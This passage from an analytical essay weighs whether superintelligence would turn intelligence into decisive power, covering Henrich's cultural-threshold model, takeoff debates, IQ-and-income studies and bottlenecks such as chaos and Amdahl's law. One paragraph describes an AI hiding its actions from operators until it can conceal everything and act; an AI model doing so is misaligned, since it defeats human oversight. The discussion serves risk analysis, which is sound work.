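A group of 1,000 loses the skill at a ratio of 8 and improves it at a ratio of 7, so a fairly small gain in learning lets the group improve a skill it would otherwise lose.

The model also shows how a much larger gain could have no effect. Suppose a species' ratio had earlier fallen from 20 to 8, a drop twelve times as large. The number of learners it needed would have fallen from about 270 million to 1,670, but a group of 1,000 would still have lost the skill. This directly answers Davis, because it describes a case in which a small improvement lets a group keep a skill after a much larger one had failed to.

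Henrich, however, uses the model to explain why human groups differ in technology. He assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities and attributes the differences in technology to differences in the number of learners. Applying the model to apes and early humans means varying α and β instead, and nobody has measured either for any hominin.

The threshold is also less sharp than the example suggests, because every skill has its own ratio and therefore its own threshold. A slightly better learner would keep a few more skills than its ancestors did, and a long series of small improvements could increase power gradually. A sudden change would require the skills to depend on one another. Henrich points out that this could happen because population size and skill affect each other. Better nets could feed more people, and the larger population could then maintain harder skills.

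### The Tasmanian case

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

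Some of the difference came from losses. At a site called Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones disappeared too, though some archaeologists think they had come from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians may never have fished. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer.

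Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 4,000 people, of whom 800 to 1,000 would have been learning any given skill. He argues that isolation left too few learners to sustain the harder skills but enough for the easier ones. He rejects the idea that the climate made the missing tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similarly cold, wet place and ate similar food, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They had also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

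Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the example. Studies of small societies suggest that people learn mostly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. When simulated learners copy only their parents, or copy whatever is most common, larger groups are no more skilled than smaller ones. Bone points, the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up, were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making more difficult things, such as woven baskets and bark canoes.

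Vaesen and his co-authors also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, such as environmental risk. Only two found the relationship Henrich predicts.

The objection about parents is weaker than it looks, because Henrich already considered a mixture in which people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the formula by *p*, which slows the change but leaves the critical number the same. The threshold would not apply only if people almost never learned from experts. The objection about bone points is more serious, because the model predicts that people lose the hardest skills first.

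In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) accused the critics of misunderstanding the work and ignoring much of the evidence. The critics responded with *Reply to Henrich et al* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), and called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in the subtitle.

The reply to Davis can hold even if Henrich is wrong about Tasmania, because it requires only that better learning makes a large difference, not that population size does. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, draws on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland to describe another way this could happen. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. The extra five percentage points double how long the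 skill lasts and give people twice as long to improve it. This produces a steep curve rather than a threshold, but that would be enough to explain why a late, small gain mattered more than earlier ones.

### Three curves

The threshold reply is a claim about the shape of the curve relating power to intelligence. The simplest alternatives are that power rises in proportion to intelligence, or that it rises quickly at first and then levels off. A threshold curve can either keep rising above the threshold or go flat.

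The table compares these curves using invented intelligence scores: 10 for an elephant, 20 for a chimpanzee, 30 for a human and 300 for a superhuman machine. The threshold is at 25, and human power is set at 100 in every row.

| Shape of the curve | Elephant | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33 | 67 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Threshold, then rising | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5,500 |
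| Threshold, then flat | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Levelling off | 67 | 89 | 100 | 129 |

The proportional curve fits the past badly. If humans are only modestly more intelligent than chimpanzees, chimpanzees should have a good share of our power, and elephants should have a good deal too. The levelling curve does worse, since it would make chimpanzees almost our equals. (A curve that levels off only above the human level would avoid this problem, but then it says nothing about animals.)

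Both threshold curves explain why elephants have no dominion over mice and why humans have so much over chimpanzees. Their predictions match for every animal that has ever lived, but differ by a factor of 55 for the machine. We can't use evidence from animals to determine which curve is right, because no animal has gone far enough past the threshold.

The threshold reply saves Bostrom's account of human history but makes it harder to extrapolate from. If humans became powerful by crossing a threshold, we can't infer much from the size of the change in their brains. A machine could be ten times as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees and gain less power than we did, unless power keeps rising steeply beyond the threshold or there is another threshold to cross. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) makes the strongest version of this point, calling the difference between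 humans and chimpanzees in understanding and technology a step from zero to one, which "cannot be repeated". A species can acquire language and cumulative culture only once.

Vinding is right that the same step can't happen twice, but this doesn't rule out a different step. Nor does going from zero to one show that going from one to a hundred is hard. Henrich's formula gives a modest example of growth after a threshold. With α/β at 7, skill grows by 0.48β per generation among 1,000 learners and by 7.4β among a million, fifteen times as fast. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion learners, doesn't quite double the rate. Perfect copying, which machines come close to, would then raise the rate by only half if β stayed the same. In this model, relative gains are largest just above the threshold and much smaller later.

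This counts somewhat against Bostrom, but the formula gives growth *per generation*. A human generation takes about 25 years, but a machine could learn from the best available system and pass on the result in far less time. Henrich's model also describes skill rather than power, and a small difference in skill can bring a large difference in power, as in war.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on apes and humans

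People who expect AI to become powerful very suddenly often cite the rise of humans as a precedent. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that it is a poor one. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, and the skills that helped them survive overlapped with these only a little. So it would not be surprising if a few simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at these activities, since its ancestors had not been selected for them.

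Christiano adds that the benefits of human intelligence go mainly to groups. Someone who passes on a useful technique helps everybody who learns it but gains little personally, and natural selection acts mostly on individuals. So selection for culture could have been weak for a long time, even though culture would eventually be enormously useful.

AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful all along. If a simple change would make an AI much better at research, somebody will probably find it early, while the system is still weak in other ways. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to increase fairly smoothly. He doesn't expect the increase to be slow, and he thinks an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy and give its owner nearly as much military capability.

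His argument also weakens Davis's objection, though he didn't intend it to. If evolution wasn't selecting for control over other species, the elephant's lack of such control is weak evidence about a machine that somebody built to be good at strategy or weapons research.

Replying to Christiano in a written exchange in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that evolution hadn't selected for the ability to develop technology, but thought that humans were still evidence about what kinds of mind are possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many since the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Yet brains that evolved for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear reactors. He concluded that some fairly small addition to an ape-like mind must improve its performance at a huge range of tasks together, and that AI developers might come across something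 similar.

He also argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. He gave human examples too, such as Bitcoin. A year earlier, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

Christiano replied that large jumps happen when few people are working on a problem, and become rare once an industry spends enormous sums on it, because developers have already made the easy improvements. He challenged Yudkowsky to name a prediction on which they disagreed, and they found this surprisingly difficult. Yudkowsky's view was compatible with almost anything happening before the final jump, so it was hard to test in advance.

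Yudkowsky is right that human evolution shows such an addition is *possible*, but it doesn't show that AI will encounter one above our level. The addition he describes took an ape-like mind to the human level. A machine that found the same one would catch up with us, and might then go further because of its speed and memory, but we have no example of a second addition that does for humans what the first did for apes.

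Other writers have asked whether developers could overlook something important, as evolution did. Ngo considers three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture and gives a rough probability that each is the main one. Advanced culture may be of little use to a species whose other abilities are below the human level (40%), natural selection may not have favoured it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). Only the second reason supports Christiano's view. If the first is correct, an ability can suddenly become valuable once other abilities are in place, however hard developers have worked on it.

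Ngo also doubts that developers pursue what they want as effectively as Christiano supposes. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version. Modern developers don't design a system's abilities directly. They train it on a task they can measure and hope that it develops other skills too, as GPT-3, an early large language model, did when OpenAI trained it to predict text. They may therefore be selecting for something other than what they want, much as evolution was.

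*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a response to Ngo, says it is almost obvious that simple changes to chimpanzees would have given them culture, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. It agrees with Christiano that the important question is whether people would fail to find such changes.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to comparing human evolution with AI training. Evolution adjusted genes once per generation, while each brain learned from scratch over a lifetime, and much of what it learned was lost when it died. Culture let each generation build on what the last one had learned, so learning began to accumulate. AI training adjusts the same network at every step, so it doesn't lose learning in this way, and Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

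This is the most persuasive reason to think that the human jump was a one-off, because it identifies the obstacle that culture removed. But it relies on a particular account of that jump, and *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against being confident in any account. Genes have been adapting to culture for about ten thousand generations, so a feature that now makes humans unusual may be a result of the jump rather than its cause. For example, children's talent for learning from adults could have evolved after culture became important.

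### Candidates for a second threshold

The most discussed threshold is the point at which machines do the research that improves them. MIRI's reply to Davis quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that people could build systems that program better than people do, and that those systems could build even better ones. If programming ability goes together with other kinds of reasoning, those would improve too.

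A calculation shows why this could produce a threshold. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to two in total, counting the first. If *k* is 0.9, it leads to ten, and if *k* is 0.99, it leads to a hundred. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where a small change in how many neutrons from each fission cause another fission can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

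*k* could reach 1, but Chalmers's argument neither shows that it would nor estimates its value. Each system could be better than the last while the total gain stays small. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, ability never rises by more than about 21%. Research may also require experiments and hardware that better programming can't supply.

Christiano agrees that machines will speed up AI research, but he expects machines that are mediocre at it to come first. He suggested to Yudkowsky that AI might double the pace of research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If this continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a single year. Some limit would stop this, but the smooth curve would still feel like a threshold to anyone living through it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has published a report that approaches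 the timing differently, starting from the computing power needed to train an AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks.

A jump might also come from machines keeping and sharing everything they learn. Pope's argument covers training, but a system may also work something out while doing a job and lose it when the job ends, unless someone stores it. Culture reduced a similar waste among humans. That human precedent is the best evidence for a jump here, though it is uncertain. Machines might gain less than humans did because they start with the contents of human libraries, whereas the first hominins to accumulate culture started with almost nothing.

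Some thresholds may also lie in the world rather than in the mind. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI planning to act without its operators noticing. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, it has good reason to wait, because the other 5% will give it away. It may need to improve only slightly to hide everything and act, but that improvement completely changes its power to get its way against resistance. Any contest with a clear winner has a somewhat similar threshold, so this kind is the easiest to believe in. It is also the easiest kind for people to move, by watching the machine more carefully or using other machines to help.

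Bostrom may not need a second threshold. Davis remarked that running faster only saves time, and MIRI replied that saving time is what makes a fast machine dangerous. A group of artificial scientists running at Bostrom's millionfold speed could do more than a century of intellectual work in an hour. Even if each year of work added only a little power, that many years might add up to a decisive lead. MIRI concedes that this advantage would shrink if the next discovery required a new particle accelerator, since the scientists would have to wait for someone to build it.

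## How far intelligence brings power among people

All living human societies have cumulative culture, so their members are past any threshold that separated humans from other animals. People in the same society also share most of its technology, so comparing them makes it easier to see what extra intelligence adds. Researchers can't measure power directly, so they compare scores on cognitive tests with income, wealth and office. Grace thinks the results count against the idea that intelligence eventually beats other advantages. Part of her evidence is an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ.

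### Income and wealth

Grace's figures match those in Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), a press release about research by Jay Zagorsky. He studied 7,403 Americans who had taken a military aptitude test and who reported their finances in 2004, when they were around 40 or a little older. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, or about $6,000 to $18,500 for 30 points. The abstract of the study itself, Zagorsky's *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), gives a higher minimum of $234 a point, or about $7,000 for 30 points.

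Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure, gives the correlation between test scores and later income in these data as 0.30. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in income that goes with differences in test scores, which is about 9%.

Zagorsky compared people in similar circumstances and found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. Even among people with an IQ above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% sometimes missed payments. His finding on wealth seems like good evidence for Grace, because wealth can pay for a company or a political campaign and so is closer to power than income is. But if intelligence helps people get into better circumstances, his comparison leaves out part of its effect.

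Swedish data suggest a much stronger link with wealth. *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) matches the tests that about a million men took for military service at 18 with their tax records decades later. The table shows how much more income went with a test score one standard deviation higher (15 points on an IQ scale). Capital income means interest, dividends and gains from selling assets.

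| Comparison | Earnings from work | Capital income |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 20% | 75% |
| Men with similar education | 8% | 30% |
| Men with similar education and occupation | 3% | 19% |
| Brothers | 15% | 40% |

(The authors describe the 75% as 60%. Their estimate is 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.56 ≈ 1.75.)

Men with higher scores also earned better returns on shares and bank deposits, so their advantage didn't come only from saving more. This is the best evidence here that intelligence brings resources and that the advantage can compound. But scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in either kind of income. Even when the average effect is large, many people who score well can be poor, and many who don't can be rich.

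Traits other than intelligence also matter for income. Psychologists interviewed the same Swedish conscripts and rated qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability. Bastani and his co-authors found that these ratings predicted earnings about as well as the cognitive tests did, but were only half as important as the tests for capital income. In *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, Lindqvist and Vestman (2011) found that men who were unemployed or poorly paid tended to lack these other qualities rather than cognitive ability.

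### Whether the advantage levels off at the top

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that average test scores rise strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, average scores level off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners score slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. The sample was 59,387 Swedish men, and Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) notes that only about 590 were in the top 1%.

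Luck could produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people do well in the model, but there are few of them and they have little room to do better. Moderately skilled people are far more common, and those who get lucky early outnumber the highly skilled among the most successful.

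In Finland and Norway, average test scores rose fastest among the highest earners instead of reaching a plateau as in Sweden. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces the abstract of the study, by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, which covered over 350,000 men in each country. The *European Sociological Review*, which had published the Swedish paper, printed the Finnish and Norwegian study in June 2025. The cause of the disagreement is unclear. Terviö's earlier draft on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), offers no firm explanation but suggests that Sweden may classify top earners' income differently, or that some future top earners there didn't try hard on the test.

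The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In all three countries, the best-paid men scored clearly above average, but most did not score exceptionally high. The top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway scored about one standard deviation above the median earner, close to the Swedish plateau. In Finland, their average score was at the 80th percentile, and only 29% were in the highest of the test's nine bands.

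Even a real plateau wouldn't show that extra intelligence stops paying. Suppose that 10 brilliant people each have a 50% chance of becoming rich, and 1,000 fairly bright people each have a 5% chance. We should expect 5 brilliant rich people and 50 fairly bright ones. Most of the rich are then only fairly bright, although being brilliant makes a person ten times as likely to get rich. (The numbers are invented.)

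Bostrom's argument depends on how people do as their intelligence increases, and there is little sign of a ceiling on that. In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris examined data on 48,558 people from four long-running British and American studies and found no point beyond which higher scores stopped helping. Terviö found that earnings rise a little faster near the top of the Finnish test scores. He also cites evidence that about 7% of the men with the best scores on the test's visual puzzles became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median.

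### Politicians and chief executives

Political office is a more direct measure of power than pay. In 2017 Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish politicians' military test scores with those of the population. Elected politicians scored higher than average and higher than their own brothers, and members of parliament scored higher than local councillors. So voters and parties seem to select for intelligence, or for something correlated with it. But Grace describes the distribution of representatives' scores as only slightly shifted from everyone else's. Linköping University (2023), summarizing the plateau study, says differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability.

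In 2018, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied chief executives using the test scores of about a million Swedish men. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. On a measure combining cognitive ability, psychologists' ratings and height, he was in the top 5%. That top 5% contained about 50,000 men, many times the number of large companies in Sweden, so most men with equally good traits never ran one.

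Some of those men presumably never wanted power. A gifted mathematician who enjoys mathematics may never try to become a minister. Because the studies measure what people ended up with, they may understate how much power someone could gain by devoting all their intelligence to getting it.

People can also earn more because of their position, without being more able. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in finance rose very sharply over several decades, but found no evidence that its workers became more talented.

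### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Suppose intelligence and power each follow a bell curve among 1,000 people, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the same as between test scores and income in Zagorsky's data.

1. The most intelligent of the 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average.
2. That person's expected power is 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 1 standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 830 of the others.
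3. The most powerful person will typically be 3.2 standard deviations above average in power. To reach that level, the most intelligent person needs to be very lucky or to have other large advantages.
4. The chance that the most intelligent person is also the most powerful is about 1.3%, or 1 in 80.

If intelligence made no difference to power, the most intelligent person in a group of 1,000 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most powerful. Intelligence raises that chance a great deal, but the most intelligent person still usually isn't the most powerful. When two people are chosen at random, the more intelligent one is the more powerful about 60% of the time.

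Finnish men with the top 1% of test scores had wages in the country's top 1% in about 11% of the years between the ages of 35 and 45. That is a high rate, although men of that age are more likely than most workers to be highly paid. In the other years, these men earned less than some people who had scored lower.

### Whether people differ too little to tell us anything

The main reply, which follows from Yudkowsky's scale, is that people differ too little in intelligence for us to learn much by comparing them about a mind far more intelligent than any person.

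The correlation between intelligence and power depends partly on how much people differ in intelligence. In the example, each standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.3 standard deviations of power, and the combined effect of everything else, such as family, money and luck, has a standard deviation of about 0.95 on the same scale. If intelligence varied ten times as much and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to 0.95. A weak correlation among people therefore doesn't show that a much larger difference in intelligence would have little effect on power.

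However, the calculation assumes that each extra step in intelligence adds the same amount of power. If so, we would expect someone about 11 standard deviations above average to match the most powerful of the 1,000. That is an IQ of over 260, far beyond what the tests can measure, and the data don't show whether the relationship stays the same that far out, gets steeper or levels off. We also can't turn these results into an elasticity, because IQ only ranks people, and someone with an IQ of 130 isn't 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

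Grace rejects the reply because she doesn't think the human range is narrow. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at somewhere between 400 and 2,800. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. On these estimates, the human range is between 0.7 and 5 times as wide as the gap between random moves and amateur play. Computers also took a long time to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997.

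Her figures for random play are, as she says, guesses from an internet forum, but even the least favourable leaves the human range wide. A bigger problem is that chess ratings measure training as well as intelligence. A brilliant adult who learned the rules last week will lose every game to a fairly bright one who has played for 20 years. So people's chess ratings could be far apart even if their brains are very similar. Random moves are also a strange substitute for a mouse, which can't play at all. The four decades that computers needed don't measure the size of the gap either, for the reason Davis gave.

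Chess is a good model of a contest decided by thinking alone. Both players start with the same pieces, see the whole board and can make any move the rules allow. Under these conditions, differences between humans are large enough for the stronger player to win almost every game. A player rated 2,000 points below their opponent should expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Outside chess, people start with very unequal resources, and intelligence has a much weaker effect on who wins. Human careers are therefore useful evidence that other factors usually dilute an advantage in ability that would be decisive at chess.

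Among people, this evidence supports Grace's view more than Bostrom's. But it also suggests that a superintelligence would win overwhelmingly in any contest that resembled chess, unless its opponents started with too large an advantage.

### Corporations

Grace takes the argument that AI could overpower humanity and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations seek power, pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and can already do things vastly beyond the ability of any individual. If those facts were enough, we should expect corporations to take control of the future, yet most people don't consider them a threat to human survival.

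She expects some people to answer that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, aren't intelligent enough, or don't act coherently enough. She argues that anyone who gives one of these answers should add it to the argument about AI, so that the argument applies to machines but not to companies.

This is a reasonable demand, and Bostrom's definitions partly meet it. A company with a million employees is far more capable than any person, but it employs only one in 8,000 of the people alive. An agent with a cognitive superpower would surpass the rest of civilisation, and the company is nowhere near doing that. The comparison therefore shows that surpassing one human is not enough to take over, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that surpasses all humans.

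Large organisations are also a poor guide to what a quality superintelligence, a mind with better ideas than any human, could do. Adding people lets an organisation do more kinds of work at once, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better idea than the best one that any member has. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, with advice from strong young players.

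Corporations haven't always stayed under control. The English East India Company began as a trading business and went on to rule much of India with its own army. Its directors had no obvious advantage in intelligence over the rulers it defeated. The company had money, disciplined troops and local allies, and its rivals were divided. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion.

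## What limits the conversion of thought into control

The East India Company conquered with money, troops and allies, and cleverer directors could hardly have done so without them. A superintelligence would also need some means of carrying out its plans. How much power it gained from greater intelligence would depend on the obstacles to carrying out those plans, and on whether more thinking could overcome them.

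### Room above human performance

Grace sorts tasks by how much headroom they seem to have, meaning how far people are from the best possible performance.

| Kind of task | Example | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| People already come close to a known best performance | Tic-tac-toe | Little |
| People already get most of the value | Designing a fork | Little |
| Doing better quickly becomes intractable | Forecasting the weather | Little |
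| Success means beating an opponent | Prosecuting and defending in court | Much |
| Thinking time sets the pace | Proving theorems | Much |
| The best possible performance may be far beyond any human | Chess | Possibly much |
| People use clumsy mental methods | Multiplying large numbers | Much |

Grace reckons that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so even a perfect designer could improve them by only about 5%. Complexity sets a different kind of limit. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the work of solving it, a machine that runs a million times faster can handle only 20 more items, because 2^20 is about a million. (It might still find an answer that is nearly the best, which is often good enough.)

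Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think it's obvious. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more doubtful in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. He says people are limited at chess by how much they can compute, at medical research by a lack of knowledge that nobody has yet, and at writing by the nature of the task. More computing power directly helps only with problems like chess, and he thinks most tasks aren't like that.

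He may be right about most tasks, but most tasks have little to do with power. Bostrom's superpowers include hacking, persuasion and strategy, which all involve trying to beat an opponent. Improving a fork soon stops being worth the effort, but it is worth improving an attack for as long as the other side keeps improving its defences. Grace accepts this, and adds that both sides may improve without either gaining anything, as when brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defence lawyers.

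In some contests, extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. Nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, because good defence always secures a draw. Well-made encryption seems to be similar. As far as anyone knows, a code-breaker can't read the message just by thinking harder, and would do better to trick whoever holds the key. A superintelligence would also have to find a way around a defence like this instead of breaking it directly.

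### Prediction

A plan is useful only if the planner can predict roughly where each step will lead. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring its current state grow exponentially, so each extra day of forecast multiplies the precision required.

Weather forecasts are useful for about ten days. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would extend that by as many as five days. If every further factor of ten added another five days, each extra day would require about 1.6 times the precision, since 1.6 to the fifth power is roughly ten.

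| Length of forecast | Precision needed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 10 times |
| 20 days | 100 times |
| 40 days | 1 million times |
| 100 days | 1 billion billion times |

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. Zhang's team thought that weather forecasts would reach a limit at about two weeks even with nearly perfect measurements and models. Greater intelligence would not help much, because the missing precision has to come from instruments.

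It is less clear whether human affairs are like the weather. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They think good forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error that remains however well anyone uses the available information. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

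The blogger Scott Alexander replied that it would be odd if evolution had brought people to the limit of forecasting ability, because human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed this kind of forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had never thought biology determined how well people forecast. Forecasters also have polls, training and computers, and will have AI too. They think forecasting doesn't benefit from vast amounts of computation as chess does, so a good team with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

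This answers Alexander's point about the savanna, but it doesn't show that today's forecasters are near the limit. Nobody knows what the irreducible error for an election is, and we would discover that it was lower than expected only if somebody beat the best teams by a wide margin. The prediction about persuasion seems weaker still, because an AI could talk to millions of people separately, learn from every conversation, and need to persuade only a few of them.

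Uncertainty also accumulates over a plan. If each step has a 90% chance of working, a ten-step plan works 35% of the time and a twenty-step plan works 12% of the time. At 99% per step, these figures rise to 90% and 82%. So where better thinking reduces errors, a modest improvement in the reliability of each step makes much longer plans feasible.

A planner can often avoid predicting very far ahead. A helmsman who corrects the course every few seconds doesn't need to predict tomorrow's waves. Greenhouses let people grow tomatoes in winter without forecasting the weather. Chaos is a serious obstacle to an elaborate scheme that nobody can adjust once it has begun, but much less of one to an agent that watches what happens and reacts quickly.

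### Speed

A machine that thinks faster can react faster, but Davis holds that speed only saves time. A slow machine can do anything a machine ten times as fast can do, if you wait ten times as long.

The artificial scientists in MIRI's reply would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years of it in three months. Bostrom argues that physics allows such speeds, since light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals.

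Davis is right about a mathematical problem with no deadline. In a contest, though, the opponent won't wait, so a general whose orders are excellent but ten days late will lose.

Bensinger compares the fast scientists to a person who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. Such a person could conceivably dominate the medieval world. But the traveller brings modern equipment, while a machine that has spent a thousand subjective years thinking in a data centre has only designs, which somebody still has to build and test.

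The computer designer Gene Amdahl showed in 1967 how to calculate the effect of speeding up only part of a job. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A scientist who thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in about five minutes but still has to wait a year for the experiments. The whole project therefore gets only about ten times faster.

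| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| A thousandth | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Bensinger's century of progress in an hour requires almost no waiting. If 115 years of ordinary research included a single hour that thinking couldn't shorten, the work would take two hours instead of one. A new particle accelerator, his example of a bottleneck, would take years to build, and he notes that this would make it easier for people to monitor and regulate what the AI was doing.

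Amdahl's law assumes that the faster thinker follows the same plan as the slower one. But the faster thinker might run a hundred experiments at once, or spend a subjective century choosing the most informative experiment. These strategies help a great deal when the experiments are independent, and much less when each depends on the result of the one before.

A tenfold speed-up would also be enough to win many contests. The United States tested its first atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did. A country whose weapons research went ten times as fast as its rivals' would add nine years to its lead every year. So bottlenecks could rule out anything like Bensinger's century in an hour and still leave the faster side with a decisive advantage.

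### Labour, machines, energy and data

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the assumption that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He rejects this assumption on his website, The Technium, because he thinks intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires. He argues that no amount of reasoning about the existing scientific literature would reveal how a cell ages.

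Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects far more from AI than Kelly does, but he also thinks other inputs will limit it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he borrowed an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Amodei suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and named five things that could keep them low:

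- Experiments, machines and living things work at their own speed.
- The necessary data may not exist.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and people's reluctance get in the way.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

He nevertheless guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up, which is the limit under Amdahl's law when a tenth of the work can't be sped up. He also expected intelligence to find ways around some of the limits over time, for example by replacing tests on live animals with tests on cells in a dish. His company sells AI, but his guesses are much more restrained than Bensinger's.

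Data can be slow to collect even when it costs little. Narayanan points out that developers have already trained AI on what is on the internet, so AI must increasingly learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop, partly because a car has to be fairly safe before anyone will let it onto the roads where it can learn to be safer.

Economists have studied these limits most closely in AI research itself, where the inputs are researchers and the computing power for their experiments. If AI systems replaced the researchers, thinking would become abundant while computing power stayed scarce. A standard formula for combining two inputs, here with equal weights, is:

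output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*C* is computing power, *L* is research labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and when it is negative, research needs some of both. In that case, if *C* and *L* both start at 1 and *C* stays fixed, output can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|), however much *L* grows.

| ρ | Most that unlimited researchers can multiply output by |
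|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 or more | No limit |

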